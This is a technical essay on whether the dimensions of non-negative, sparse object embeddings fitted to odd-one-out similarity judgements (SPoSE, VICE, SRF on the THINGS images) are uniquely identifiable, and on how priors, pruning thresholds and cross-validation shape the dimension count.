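The uniqueness theorem assumes exact similarities. When similarities contain errors, a table that is unique in theory can be impossible to distinguish from a very different one. If the larger weights in the table of six objects were 2.1 instead of 2, the table would satisfy the sufficiently scattered condition. But if we then applied the same rotation and set the slightly negative weights (−0.03) to zero, the new table would reproduce every similarity to within 0.14, so with noisy judgements either set of columns could fit better.

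*Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) analyses how noise affects a related method, which models each data point as a mixture of a few unknown ingredients, with proportions that add up to one. The method finds the ingredients that enclose the data in the smallest possible volume, while allowing each point to differ from its mixture by up to a small distance ε.

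They report from earlier work that, under the plain scattered condition, there are data at any noise level, however low, for which the best solution is far from the truth. So they strengthen the condition by widening the cone, replacing √(r − 1) in its formula with a smaller number p. At p = 1 the cone fills the whole corner and the condition becomes separability.

For any p below √(r − 1), the error in the ingredients is provably at most proportional to the square root of ε if the noise is low enough. If the data come close to containing a pure example of each ingredient, the leading part of the error is proportional to ε.

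How low the noise must be depends strongly on the number of dimensions, r. The noise limit in the general theorem shrinks as r^4.5 grows, and r^4.5 is about 40 million for 49 dimensions. With nearly pure examples, the power is 1.5, which gives 343. Both results are worst-case guarantees with unspecified constants, and neither covers similarity matrices, so we can't use them to determine how much noise an object embedding can tolerate. They suggest that nearly pure objects are valuable even when the weaker condition would be enough in theory.

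### Whether object embeddings meet the condition

The 49-dimensional SPoSE embedding of Zheng and colleagues is not separable, since every object in it has at least three non-zero weights. But this count treats a weight of 0.01 like a weight of 2, and an object with one large weight and two tiny ones would nearly fix its axis. Exact uniqueness still has to come from the scattered condition or the L1 penalty.

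No one seems to have published a check of the scattered condition on an odd-one-out embedding. The check is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large table. Gillis and Luce nevertheless show that it is often manageable, and they believe their two-stage algorithm is the first to do it exactly.

The first stage is easy. It tests, for each dimension, whether some mixture of objects has no weight on that dimension and equal weight on all the others. For "animal", the mixture would have to consist of non-animals that together cover every other dimension, including any for birds or fur. If the test fails for any dimension, the table doesn't meet the condition.

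The second stage looks for a rival axis, which is a direction on which no object has a negative weight. It finds the longest such direction whose entries add up to 1. If the greatest length is 1 and only the existing axes reach it, the table meets the condition. This search is the hard part, and Gillis and Luce run it in Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that divides the space of possible directions into smaller and smaller boxes and discards those that can't contain a longer one. The search can stop as soon as it finds any direction longer than 1.

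On random tables with up to 10 dimensions and ten rows per dimension, this took 6.3 seconds or less on average. The method can handle a few dozen dimensions and a few thousand rows, so an embedding with 1,854 objects and 49 or 66 dimensions is near its limit. The first stage and a search for nested columns would still be quick.

There is some reason to think the SPoSE embedding meets the scattered condition. The condition requires every column to have at least r − 1 zeros, which is 48 for this embedding. If a typical object has weight on 14 of the 49 dimensions, an average column has roughly 1,300 zeros. Having many objects also helps. In Gillis and Luce's tests, more tables met the condition with ten rows per dimension than with five, and THINGS has about 38 objects per dimension. Fu and colleagues describe the condition as fairly mild for random tables, though they used an approximate test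 that can miss a rival axis.

These tests placed the zeros at random, but in a real embedding the zeros follow categories. If all the furry objects are animals, thousands of zeros elsewhere in the table won't separate "furry" from "animal". The scattered condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a table that fails it can still be unique. Finding a pair of nested columns would be more conclusive, because it would prove that non-negativity alone doesn't fix those columns.

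### Recovering known dimensions

SRF is a good test of what non-negativity can do by itself, because it has no sparsity penalty. It looks for the non-negative table W whose products come closest to the measured similarities, by minimising

½ Σ (Sᵢⱼ − wᵢ₁wⱼ₁ − wᵢ₂wⱼ₂ − … − wᵢᵣwⱼᵣ)²

over all the pairs with a measurement. It leaves out any pair without one, instead of filling in a guess.

For odd-one-out data, Mahner and colleagues calculate the similarity of two objects as (c + 1) / (m + 2), where m is the number of trials that included both objects and c is the number of those trials in which the person judged them the most similar pair. The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when there are few trials. This correction matters because each pair appears only about eight times on average in the 4.70 million judgements.

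This similarity is a proportion, averaged over whichever third objects happened to appear, whereas SPoSE's similarity enters the choice probabilities through an exponential. SRF and SPoSE therefore factorise different matrices, and they might not find the same dimensions even with unlimited data and a unique solution for each.

To test whether SRF can recover known dimensions, Mahner and colleagues generated tables of non-negative weights from a Dirichlet distribution, with one row per object and each row adding up to one. When the distribution's parameter α is small, most objects have nearly all their weight on one or a few dimensions, and when it is large, every object spreads its weight over many. The researchers calculated the similarities, fitted SRF with the correct number of dimensions, matched the fitted columns to the true ones and measured the correlations.

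SRF recovered the dimensions accurately when α was low or moderate, and less well as the dimensions became more diffuse and overlapping. Adding noise reduced recovery only modestly. The geometry predicts the effect of α. When α is small, some objects lie close to each axis, but when it is large, all the objects lie near the centre line, so the axes can rotate without making any coordinate negative.

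No table in these simulations has strictly unique axes, because a Dirichlet distribution with positive α never produces an exact zero. Good recovery at low α therefore shows that nearly pure objects are enough in practice. However, the simulations favoured SRF by using the product rule that SRF assumes and by drawing every object's weights independently from one distribution, so there were no nested categories.

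In another simulation, with more realistic weights, Mahner and colleagues repeatedly sampled 50 objects and 5 dimensions from the SPoSE embedding, calculated the similarities and added noise. They tested whether each original dimension was detectable in SRF's recovered columns. SRF detected the dimensions more often than representational similarity analysis, a standard method that compares whole similarity matrices. This is encouraging because SPoSE's dimensions are correlated. But detection requires only a correlation reliably above chance, so a column that mixes two dimensions could pass the test for either.

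### Properties with two ends

Non-negativity also limits what a dimension can represent. Some properties, such as size, have two ends. If weights could be negative, one column could give a thimble −1, a chair 0 and a ship +1. That column would then add 1 to the similarity of two small objects or two large ones, and subtract 1 from the similarity of a small object and a large one.

A non-negative column can't do this, because it can only add similarity. One option is to represent only one end of the scale. A "large" column makes ships and lorries more similar, but it gives the thimble and the chair both a weight of zero, so it doesn't group small objects together. Labelling this column "size" would be misleading, because it doesn't distinguish small objects from medium ones.

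The other way is to use two columns, and this can reproduce people's choices exactly. If an object's size is s, between −1 and 1, give it a weight of (1 + s)/√2 on "large" and (1 − s)/√2 on "small". The similarity of two objects is then

(1 + sᵢ)(1 + sⱼ)/2 + (1 − sᵢ)(1 − sⱼ)/2 = 1 + sᵢsⱼ

This is the similarity from the original column plus 1. Odd-one-out choices depend only on differences between similarities, so the added constant doesn't affect them. The thimble has 0 on "large" and 1.41 on "small", the ship has the reverse, and the chair has 0.71 on both.

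A two-ended property may take up two columns of a non-negative embedding, so the number of columns is not a count of the properties that people use. The weights also become harder to interpret, because the chair's two weights of 0.71 don't mean that it is both large and small.

### Non-negative neurons

Neuroscientists have similarly asked why some neurons respond to a single property of the world and others to mixtures. Non-negativity might help explain this, since a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2023), Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues proved that if neurons must have non-negative activity and the network also minimises the energy it uses for activity and connections, separate neurons represent independent properties.

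The reason is that a neuron needs a baseline to represent values below average. If two properties each vary between −1 and 1, a neuron that represents one of them has to add 1 to keep its activity from going negative. If we measure energy by average squared activity and all four combinations of extreme values are equally common, two such neurons together use 4 units. Two neurons that represent the sum and the difference of the properties, each divided by √2, carry the same information but use 6 units, because both properties can be extreme at once and the neurons therefore need a higher baseline.

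The result changes if the two properties are never extreme together, so that whenever one is at −1 or 1, the other is at 0. Separate neurons then use 3 units and the mixed ones use only 2, although the properties are uncorrelated in both cases. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues generalised this in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2025), deriving the exact conditions under which separate neurons are optimal in a simple linear network. The combinations of values that occur must be spread widely enough, but the properties don't need to be independent.

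This closely resembles the scattered condition, and it makes non-negativity a more plausible basis for object dimensions than varimax, whose theory requires independent factors. The analogy is limited because a similarity embedding, unlike a neuron, has no adjustable baseline. Mixed neurons often use more energy because they need a higher baseline, but rotating an embedding leaves the sum of each object's squared weights unchanged. If more than one rotation keeps all the weights non-negative, a penalty on squared weights would not favour any of them over the others.

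## How the sparsity prior chooses between solutions

When non-negativity still allows the axes to rotate, a penalty on the weights can favour some orientations over others. The fitted axes then depend on the form of the penalty.

### The sum of the weights

Suppose two objects have arrows of length one that lie 45 degrees apart. If they sit symmetrically between the axes, each has one weight of 0.92 and one of 0.38, and the four weights add up to 2.61. If we turn the axes until the first object lies on one of them, its weights become 1 and 0, the other object's become 0.71 and 0.71, and the sum falls to 2.41. Turning them the other way until the second object lies on an axis also gives 2.41, and every position in between gives more. The L1 penalty therefore narrows a continuous range of axis positions to two equally good tables of weights. These tables differ by more than the order of their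 columns, because a different object has only one nonzero weight in each.

A squared penalty, usually called L2, discourages long arrows. It is 2 at every position, so it doesn't affect the choice of axes.

Other objects usually break the tie. The sled dog, saddle and horseshoe from the previous section had arrows of length 2 at 20, 45 and 65 degrees. Their weights total about 8.0 on the original axes, 7.5 after the full anticlockwise turn and 7.4 after the full clockwise turn, so the L1 penalty selects the clockwise turn. If the saddle were at 40 degrees instead of 45, its similarities to the other two would each change by only 0.13, but the penalty would select the anticlockwise turn, which puts the axes 45 degrees from where the clockwise turn puts them.

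Rotating the table does not change the sum of the squared column totals. Among non-negative numbers whose squares have a fixed sum, the plain sum is smallest when the numbers are as unequal as possible. When no weight is negative, the L1 penalty depends only on the plain sum of the column totals, so among rotations without negative weights, it selects the one that concentrates the weight most heavily in some columns. That rotation does not always give the table with the most zeros, as this invented example shows.

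| Object | Animal | Tool | New 1 | New 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goat | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Otter | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Carthorse | 1.50 | 2.60 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

Both versions give the same similarities. The L1 penalty selects the new version because its weights total 5.73, compared with 6.10 in the original, even though the new version has one zero and the original has two.

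Factor analysts have studied how well this kind of penalty recovers sparse factors. In *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using $L^p$ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022) raise the absolute value of each weight to a power p between 0 and 1, then sum the results. At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and as p approaches zero it approaches the number of non-zero weights. With p = 0.5, the penalty is 4.84 for the animal and tool columns above and 5.01 for the new columns, so it favours the original columns.

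Liu and colleagues prove that if every row has weight on at most one factor, all these penalties are lowest at the true factors. They also give a table of seven rows, three of which have weight on both factors, where p = 0.5 recovers the true factors and L1 does not. Their problem is harder than ours because they allow negative weights and axes that aren't at right angles. In a similarity embedding, non-negativity alone would fix the axes for that table, because each factor has a row with weight on it alone. Liu and colleagues report that L1 usually gives similar results to smaller powers in practice, and recommend trying it first because smaller powers make the minimum harder to find.

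### Merging duplicate dimensions

SPoSE begins with more columns than it needs, so a dimension can also be split across two columns without violating non-negativity. If one column holds every object's weight on "metallic" and another is empty, we can divide each metallic weight by √2 and put the result in both columns. Each copy contributes half of the original similarity, so all the similarities stay the same. But the total weight is multiplied by √2, which raises the L1 penalty on that dimension by about 41%. The L1 penalty therefore favours keeping one column and leaving the other empty. An L2 penalty favours neither solution, because the sum of the squared weights is the same in both.

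Zheng and colleagues use this argument in their supplement to explain why SPoSE leaves some columns nearly empty, and they extend it to dimensions that are similar but not identical. The fit can replace two such columns, X₁ and X₂, with the single column (X₁ + X₂)/√2, which reduces their combined L1 penalty by 29%. The resulting error in the similarity of two objects is half the product of their X₁ − X₂ values, so it is small when the columns nearly agree.

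For example, suppose a fork has weights of 1.2 on "metallic" and 1.0 on "shiny", a key has 1.0 on both, and a mirror has 0.8 and 1.2. The merged column has weights of 1.56, 1.41 and 1.41. The similarity of fork and mirror changes from 2.16 to 2.20, the other two similarities between different objects do not change, and the total weight drops from 6.2 to 4.4. Unless the data clearly favour 2.16 over 2.20, the fit will return the merged column. Someone who looks at its top objects might label it "metallic", even though people in this example used two properties.

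Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that merging can hide real dimensions, but argue that a few merged dimensions may be easier to interpret than many that look redundant, and that the data may be unable to separate very similar dimensions anyway. The second point is fair for a given set of trials. It also means that whether an embedding has one column or several similar ones can depend on the strength of the penalty relative to the amount of data.

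### VICE's objections to the L1 penalty

*VICE* (Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) keeps SPoSE's formula for choices but replaces its penalty, and describes both penalties as priors. SPoSE's L1 penalty on non-negative weights corresponds to an exponential prior, with a density proportional to exp(−λx) for a weight x. The negative logarithm of this density is the penalty λx, up to a constant.

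One of Muttenthaler and colleagues' objections to the L1 penalty is that it shrinks large weights. It adds λ to the loss for every unit of weight, so it pushes a weight of 2 towards zero as hard as a weight of 0.02. In SPoSE, between 6 and 11 dominant dimensions account for most of the predictive performance for an object. They warn that a penalty strong enough to remove more of the other dimensions might shrink the dominant ones too much.

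They also object to the shape of the exponential prior, because a single number, λ, controls both how many weights are near zero and how large the others are. Suppose we want 71% of weights to be below 0.1, which is roughly the share of zeros for a typical object in the 49-dimensional embedding. An exponential distribution with that property has a mean of 0.08, and we would expect fewer than one of the table's 90,846 weights to exceed 1. In the actual embedding, one column averages 0.64 and reaches 2.3.

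Muttenthaler and colleagues support this objection with histograms of the two most important SPoSE dimensions, which show a narrow spike at zero and a low, wide spread of larger weights instead of the smooth decline of an exponential curve. The L1 penalty itself pushes small weights to zero and so helps create the spike, which weakens this evidence. The wide spread of larger weights is harder to attribute to the penalty, because the penalty works against such a spread.

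Zheng and colleagues removed columns with an average weight below 0.02 per object. Finally, Muttenthaler and colleagues object that this threshold is arbitrary, and note that no theory supports it.

### The spike-and-slab prior

VICE uses a *spike-and-slab prior*, which is a mixture of two Gaussian distributions centred on zero:

p(x) = π N(x; 0, σ²spike) + (1 − π) N(x; 0, σ²slab)

The spike is narrow and covers weights close to zero, while the slab is wide and covers the rest. A weight comes from the spike with prior probability π. This split is meant to separate whether a dimension is relevant to an object from how important it is to that object.

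In *Supplementary for “VICE”*, Muttenthaler and colleagues report the settings that predicted held-out choices best. For the THINGS objects, the spike had a standard deviation of 0.125, the slab had one of 0.5, and π was 0.6. We can convert this prior into a penalty by taking its negative logarithm and setting the value at zero to 0. For weights above about 0.5, the result is very close to

1.95 + 2x²

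The 1.95 is a fixed penalty for each weight outside the spike, and the 2x² comes from the slab. The 2x² term is an L2 penalty, so it doesn't affect the choice of axes. That leaves only the fixed penalty, so the prior comes close to counting the non-zero weights.

For the two objects 45 degrees apart, the spike-and-slab penalty is 11.64 in the symmetrical position and 9.84 with either object on an axis, so the prior favours putting an object on an axis, as L1 does. For the goat, the otter and the carthorse, L1 selects the new columns, but the spike-and-slab prior selects the original animal and tool columns because they have four non-zero weights rather than five. Two researchers with identical similarities could therefore get different dimensions if one used SPoSE's L1 penalty and the other used VICE's spike-and-slab prior.

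Statisticians use a related prior, the spike-and-slab LASSO, to choose between rotations in factor analysis. This prior is a mixture of two Laplace distributions, and *A Review of Bayesian Methods for Infinite Factorisations* (2023) explains that it favours rotations that make many loadings zero.

The new prior still shrinks large weights. With the THINGS settings, the penalty is twice as steep at a weight of 2 as at a weight of 1, whereas the L1 penalty is equally steep at both. The supplement describes the much heavier penalty on large weights than on small ones as an advantage for the optimisation. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compare the prior to the Elastic Net, a regression method that combines an L1 penalty with a squared penalty. A wider slab would shrink large weights less.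 The researchers tried slabs with standard deviations up to 8, but 0.5 gave the best predictions.

### How VICE fits and prunes the table

SPoSE returns one number for each weight. VICE returns a Gaussian distribution, with a mean that serves as the weight and a standard deviation that measures its uncertainty. It finds these by minimising the average of

(1/n) [log q(X) − log p(X)] − (1/n) Σ log Pr(the pair that the person chose)

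where n is the number of trials, p is the prior and q is the product of the Gaussians for all the weights. The average is over tables X drawn at random from q. At each step, the program draws one such table, sets its negative entries to zero, calculates the probabilities of the choices in a small batch of trials, and adjusts the means and standard deviations. The log q term penalises distributions that are narrower than the data justify. This is *variational inference*, which replaces the full range of tables compatible with the data by a simpler distribution that a computer can handle.

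Muttenthaler and colleagues chose a distribution with a single peak so that its mean could represent the object. If two sets of axes fit equally well, like the two best positions in the first example, a single peak can describe only one of them closely. The standard deviations then measure how far each weight could vary around that solution, not how different it would be in the other, so a weight can have a small standard deviation even though its dimension is not identifiable.

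The standard deviations provide a better way to remove columns. For each object in a column, VICE calculates the probability that its weight is zero or less. With a standard deviation of 0.2, this probability is 0.6% for a mean weight of 0.5 and 31% for a mean weight of 0.1. VICE treats these probabilities as p-values and applies a standard correction for testing many objects at once, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the objects it accepts as having a positive weight. It then removes every column with five or fewer accepted objects.

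With 1,854 objects, the correction is strict for rare properties. A column with weight on exactly six objects survives only if all six means are at least about 3.6 standard deviations above zero. A property that only four objects share cannot survive, however strongly it affects people's choices. VICE's rule accounts for uncertainty but still relies on a chosen cut-off of five, a convention from research on lists of named properties.

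The fit stops when the number of remaining columns has not changed for 500 passes through the data, whether or not the axes are still rotating.

### Why more trials weaken the prior, and where they do not

Every trial adds a term to the part of the objective that measures fit, but the prior enters only once. If we divide the objective by the number of trials, n, the prior's share is proportional to 1/n and approaches zero as the data grow. The full THINGS training set has about 1.3 million trials, so each object appears in about 2,100 of them. With 5% of the data, each object appears in about 106, and the same prior has 20 times as much influence on the object's weights.

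This reasoning does not apply to the choice between rotations, which depends only on the prior. In the two-object example, the difference between 11.64 and 9.84 means that VICE's prior makes the table with an object on an axis about six times as probable as the symmetrical one, and adding more trials does not change that ratio.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) quotes the saying "there is no Bayesian free lunch", meaning that a prior lets us analyse a model that the data do not fully determine, but we learn nothing from the data about the undetermined part. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a prior can sometimes identify a parameter that the data alone do not. By that standard, the axes of a sparse embedding may well be identified, but by the assumption of sparsity rather than by people's choices.

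A very weak penalty can be enough to select the axes. Liu and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on how the solution varies, the L1-penalised solution approaches the rotation with the smallest sum of weights as the penalty's strength approaches zero. Their proof is for factor analysis, but the same reasoning applies whenever every rotation fits equally well, because then only the penalty, however small, distinguishes between them.

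In practice, training may not find the best axes when the penalty is very weak. Both SPoSE and VICE estimate the direction of each step from random batches of trials, which adds noise. As n grows, VICE's prior pushes less and less along the directions that do not affect the fit, while the noise from a batch of a given size stays about the same. The final axes could then depend on the random starting point.

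### Runs on small data sets

To see how much the prior matters when data are scarce, Muttenthaler and colleagues divided the THINGS training set into equal parts in four ways, with each part containing 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the trials. They fitted VICE and SPoSE to each part with 20 random seeds and tested all the fits on the same held-out triplets.

With 5% of the data, or roughly 65,000 trials, SPoSE did no better than guessing, while VICE did much better. With 10%, SPoSE's accuracy varied widely between seeds and between parts of the data, while VICE's varied little. The differences in accuracy were statistically significant at both sizes but shrank as the data grew. On the full training set, VICE predicted 63.8% of choices correctly and SPoSE 63.7%, although VICE used fewer dimensions. The two models' predicted probabilities were also about equally close to the distribution of people's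 answers.

The two methods also predicted about equally well on two other full data sets, one of 2,372 adjectives and one of 36 foods. SPoSE scored 56.2% to the other method's 55.9% on adjectives and 69.8% to 69.3% on foods, but neither difference was statistically significant.

SPoSE probably failed on the smallest subsets because the penalty outweighed the data. If the penalty shrinks nearly all the weights to zero, every pair has the same similarity and the model predicts no better than chance. The supplement reports the best penalty settings only for the full data sets. If the researchers used those settings for the smaller subsets too, some of VICE's advantage may come from settings that suit small samples better, rather than from the shape of its prior.

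These results are a good reason for a psychologist with a few hundred volunteers to use VICE. They do not show that its axes are closer to the properties people use, because the test measured only VICE's predictions.

### What tuning by prediction can justify

Researchers usually justify a penalty's strength by its effect on held-out data. Zheng and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.0070 to 0.0100 in steps of 0.0002 and kept 0.008. Muttenthaler and colleagues tried 180 combinations of spike, slab and π, with 20 seeds each.

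Testing predictions on held-out trials is a sound way to decide how much to shrink the similarities. If the penalty is too weak, the table fits the noise in individual answers, and if it is too strong, the table misses real differences between objects. Both mistakes make predictions worse, so the held-out trials can reveal them. They can also reveal a mistaken merger of two columns, if it changed the similarities enough to affect people's choices.

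Prediction is a less reliable guide to the number of columns. Mahner and colleagues explain the problem for similarity matrices in their work on SRF, the method with no sparsity penalty. The entries of such a matrix depend on one another, so once the training data include enough of them, they largely determine the entries held out for testing. A table with too many columns can then score well without predicting anything new. To avoid this, SRF hides many of the entries before cross-validation begins.

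A formal guarantee about prediction does not help identify the axes either. Muttenthaler and colleagues derive a bound on how many trials are enough to keep the error rate on new triplets close to the error rate on the training data. For 1,854 objects and 49 dimensions, their suggested settings give about 7.3 million trials for a margin of ten percentage points. That is more than five times the size of their training set, so the bound is very conservative. Even with that many trials, the bound would apply equally to two tables that make the same predictions with different columns.

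All rotations predict equally well, so tuning cannot justify preferring the axes selected by one form of penalty to those selected by another. Even settings that do change the similarities have little effect on predictions. With default settings, VICE's accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of the best tuned version on all three data sets.

The case for a sparse solution therefore depends on a claim about people. Mahner and colleagues make the usual claim that a few properties are typically enough to characterise a real-world object. If that is true of the properties people use to compare objects, it is a reason to prefer tables with few non-zero weights. It supports the spike-and-slab prior more directly than L1, which can select a table with fewer zeros. But the claim is about objects in general, so it could be true even if a particular column, such as "metallic", combined two properties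 that people treat as separate.

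## Why the number of dimensions changes

Researchers have published several dimension counts for the same 1,854 photographs. Some differ because the researchers had more data, and others because they used a different method on the same data.

| Judgements | Method | Columns kept | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.46 million | SPoSE, 2019 | Average weight of at least 0.02 | 49 |
| About 1.46 million | SPoSE, refitted in 2022 | Average weight of at least 0.02 | 52 |
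| About 1.46 million | VICE, 2022 | More than five objects reliably above zero | 44 |
| 4.70 million | SPoSE, 2023 | At least one weight of 0.1 or more | 66 |
| 4.70 million | SRF, 2026 | As many as best predict hidden similarities | 35 |

The two counts from 2022 are averages over 20 fits by Muttenthaler and colleagues.

### From 49 dimensions to 66

With the original 1.46 million trials, adding more data had stopped improving SPoSE's predictions, but the number of columns was still growing. To decide how many more trials to collect, Hebart and colleagues forecast where the growth would end. They took the first 100,000 trials, then 200,000, and so on up to 1.4 million, fitted four embeddings at each of these 14 sizes, and averaged the four counts. Through the averages they drew the curve

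number of dimensions = a + b e^(−cx)

where x is the number of trials and b is negative. As x grows, the second term shrinks and the curve levels off at a, which came out at 67.54. The curve predicted about 66.5 dimensions for 4.5 to 5 million trials. They collected 4.70 million, and the embedding they chose, the most reproducible of 72 fits, has 66.

That forecast is impressive because it extended to more than three times the data used to fit the curve, but it is weaker evidence that growth stops near 67. A curve of this form always levels off, so the data determined only the height of the ceiling, not whether there was one. The 95% interval for the ceiling, 61.94 to 74.82, has the same limitation, because Hebart and colleagues resampled the counts and refitted the same kind of curve to obtain it. The count could still rise slowly beyond 5 million trials.

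We should expect this kind of growth from a penalised fit. In the earlier example of the fork, the key and the mirror, a small data set would leave "metallic" and "shiny" merged. With more trials, the evidence against the merged column accumulates until it outweighs the reduction in penalty from merging, and the columns separate. The best value of the penalty λ also fell, from 0.008 for the original data to 0.00385 for the larger set, which reduced the penalty on additional columns.

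Many of the 66 dimensions closely resemble one of the original 49. Others come from splitting an old dimension, such as one that mixed plants with the colour green. Some are narrower than before, covering desserts, for example, instead of food in general. A split increases the number of dimensions but doesn't necessarily add a property, since plants and green things both already had high weights in the old dimension.

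Some of the 17 additional dimensions may be there because the rule for discarding columns changed. Zheng and colleagues discarded columns with an average weight below 0.02, so a column's weights had to total at least 37 across the 1,854 objects for it to be kept. If 20 objects had a weight of 1.5 on some property and the rest had zero, the total would be 30 and they would have discarded the column. Hebart and colleagues would have kept it, because they discarded a column only if all its weights were below 0.1. However, both rules give the same count if the fit leaves a clear gap between nearly empty columns and the others.

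### What the additional dimensions add

The additional dimensions add almost nothing to overall accuracy. Hebart and colleagues report 64.60% for the original embedding and 64.13% for the new one, with similar ceilings for the two data sets. Mahner and colleagues' 35-dimensional SRF embedding correctly predicts 15 fewer choices in every 10,000 than the 66-dimensional SPoSE embedding. With an estimated ceiling of 67.67%, SRF achieves 89.2% of the possible improvement over guessing and SPoSE achieves 89.7%. Both predict similarities among the 48 test objects equally well, with a correlation of 0.90.

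However, these tests are poor at detecting fine distinctions. Suppose a dimension matters only when people compare animals with each other, and 100 of the 1,854 objects are animals. The chance that a random triplet contains three animals is about 1 in 6,600. When it contains two animals and a hammer, nearly everyone will pair the animals with or without that dimension. The dimension could therefore be important to how people think about animals but have no visible effect on accuracy. The 48 test objects have the same drawback because each comes from a different category.

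Mahner and colleagues' ranking of SPoSE dimensions by variance is consistent with this. The dimensions that vary most across objects cover broad groups such as food and animals. The dimensions for soft, fluffy things and for the colour orange are among those that vary least, and they contribute little to the similarity of most pairs of objects.

Hebart and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test with eight published sets of similarity ratings, each confined to one category: two sets of animals, two of vehicles, and one each of food, fruit, vegetables and furniture. They used each embedding to predict how similar people would find the objects when they saw them only with others from the same category. The 66-dimensional embedding predicted the ratings better in seven of the eight sets, and the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.041 higher on average.

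So the larger embedding contains more detail, but it was also fitted to three times as many trials, which should make the weights more accurate even in the columns that were there before. Isolating the contribution of the 17 extra columns would require fitting both 49 and 66 columns to the full 4.70 million trials and comparing the results within categories. The same test would show whether SRF's 35 columns miss anything that SPoSE's 66 capture.

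### Thresholds and held-out prediction

SPoSE sets the number of dimensions by counting the columns that remain after the penalty and the threshold are applied. It never compares a table of 49 columns with one of 48, and held-out trials affect the number only through the choice of λ. Zheng and colleagues accordingly describe the number of dimensions as something to determine "heuristically".

VICE replaces the threshold with its statistical rule. Muttenthaler and colleagues applied both methods to the same data sets. VICE kept somewhat fewer dimensions than SPoSE for the THINGS objects (44 against 52) and almost the same number for adjectives (21 against 22). For 36 foods, though, VICE kept 5 dimensions and SPoSE kept 16, and their predictions were about equally accurate. People had judged every possible triplet of these foods, so a shortage of triplets can't explain the difference.

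SRF tests the count itself. For each candidate number of columns, it goes through these steps:

1. Set aside some of the known similarities and fit the table to the rest.
2. Multiply the rows of the fitted table to predict the similarities it has not seen.
3. Average the squared errors of these predictions.

Mahner and colleagues repeated this 25 times for each candidate number of columns, chose the number with the lowest average error, and refitted the table with that many columns to all the similarities. This method, called *cross-validation*, justifies the choice better than a threshold does, provided that the similarities set aside are a real test.

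### When hidden similarities are not really hidden

Mahner and colleagues argue that in a similarity matrix they often are not, because the visible entries can determine the hidden ones.

Suppose there is one dimension, and the bison, the horse and the cow have weights of 2, 3 and 4 on it. The bison's similarity to itself is 4, to the horse 6 and to the cow 8. If we hide the similarity between the horse and the cow, we can recover it from these three numbers as 6 × 8 / 4 = 12, which matches the product of their weights, 3 × 4.

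With r dimensions, we need r reference objects instead of one. Let A be the table of the reference objects' similarities to each other and themselves, and let u and v list the similarities of two other objects to the reference objects. If A can be inverted, which is almost always the case, the similarity of the two other objects is

uᵀ A⁻¹ v

The reference objects' similarities to themselves and to every other object determine the remaining similarities. With 1,854 objects and 35 dimensions, 64,260 pairs include a reference object, which is 3.7% of all pairs. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the pairs. A random sample has to be larger than the chosen set, but standard results on matrix completion show that a large enough one also determines the rest.

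Without noise, a table with the true number of columns can predict every hidden entry perfectly. A table with more columns can too, because it can leave the extra columns empty. The error therefore drops to zero at the true number and stays there, so choosing the number with the lowest error does not single out the true one.

Real similarities are noisy, so additional columns will fit some of the errors in the visible entries, which should make predictions of the hidden entries slightly worse. But when the visible entries far outnumber the weights, the predictions may worsen too little for us to identify the true number of dimensions from them. Mahner and colleagues conclude that ordinary cross-validation tends to select too many dimensions.

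Their remedy is a smaller training set. They first count how many of the strongest patterns in the matrix (its leading eigenvectors) remain stable when they remove random pairs. They then find the smallest share of pairs that preserves at least 90% of the strength of those patterns, which is 65% for the THINGS judgements. To train on that share, they keep a random 81% of the pairs, set the others aside until the final fit, and run five-fold cross-validation on the pairs they kept. Each fit trains on four fifths of the 81%, or about 65% of all pairs.

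It is hard to say whether 65% is low enough. 65% of the similarities is about 1.1 million, or 17 for every weight in a 35-column table. In theory, the threshold is the number of weights multiplied by some power of the logarithm of the number of objects, up to a constant. With a constant of one, the first power gives about 490,000 similarities, well below what SRF trains on, and the second gives 3.7 million, more than the full data contains. The theory also doesn't rule out the opposite mistake, since SRF chooses the number of columns with a third of the similarities missing and may settle on fewer than the full data would support.

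Hiding pairs leaves another dependence in odd-one-out data, because SRF counts each answer towards three similarities. If someone picks the odd one out of a bison, a horse and a hammer, and the bison–horse similarity is hidden, their answer still affects the two visible similarities. Hiding whole trials would avoid this.

In simulations with a known number of dimensions, SRF's procedure came closer to the true number than two standard methods, the scree test and parallel analysis. The scree test uses the point where the matrix's eigenvalues level off, while parallel analysis keeps dimensions whose eigenvalues exceed those of random data. This result supports the procedure as a whole, but the comparison did not include ordinary cross-validation, so we can't tell from it how much the smaller training set helps.

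### The cost of a wrong count

If the methods disagree about the count, it matters how much damage a wrong one does. Mahner and colleagues address this with a bound. Suppose the true table has r* columns and the fitted one has r. Match the columns as well as possible, pair any left over with an empty column, and add up the squared differences between the weights. As a share of the sum of squared weights in the true table, this error is on average at least about

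(1 − (r/r*)^¼)²

The formula gives 3.0% if the true number of dimensions is 35 and the fit has 66 columns, and 2.2% if the true number is 66 and the fit has 35 columns.

The derivation assumes that both tables fit the data equally well and have the same expected similarities, that the objects' rows are independent, and that the columns within a table are the same size on average and barely overlap. Under these conditions, the sum of squared similarities is roughly r times the square of a column's sum of squared weights. Two tables with different r can therefore have the same total only if the sum of squared weights over the whole table grows in proportion to √r. The formula gives the smallest possible distance between two tables whose sums of squared weights differ by this factor.

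This lower bound only rules out smaller errors, so errors of 3% and 60% are both compatible with it. Its slow growth therefore doesn't support Mahner and colleagues' conclusion that SRF is fairly tolerant of a wrong count.

A simple calculation suggests that the error could be far larger. The sum of squared weights in a table equals the sum of the diagonal of its similarity matrix, so two tables with the same similarities have the same sum. If the 66 columns were equal in size, the 31 without a counterpart would account for 47% of that sum, all of it error. Actual columns vary a lot in size, and the error could be much lower if those 31 were all small.

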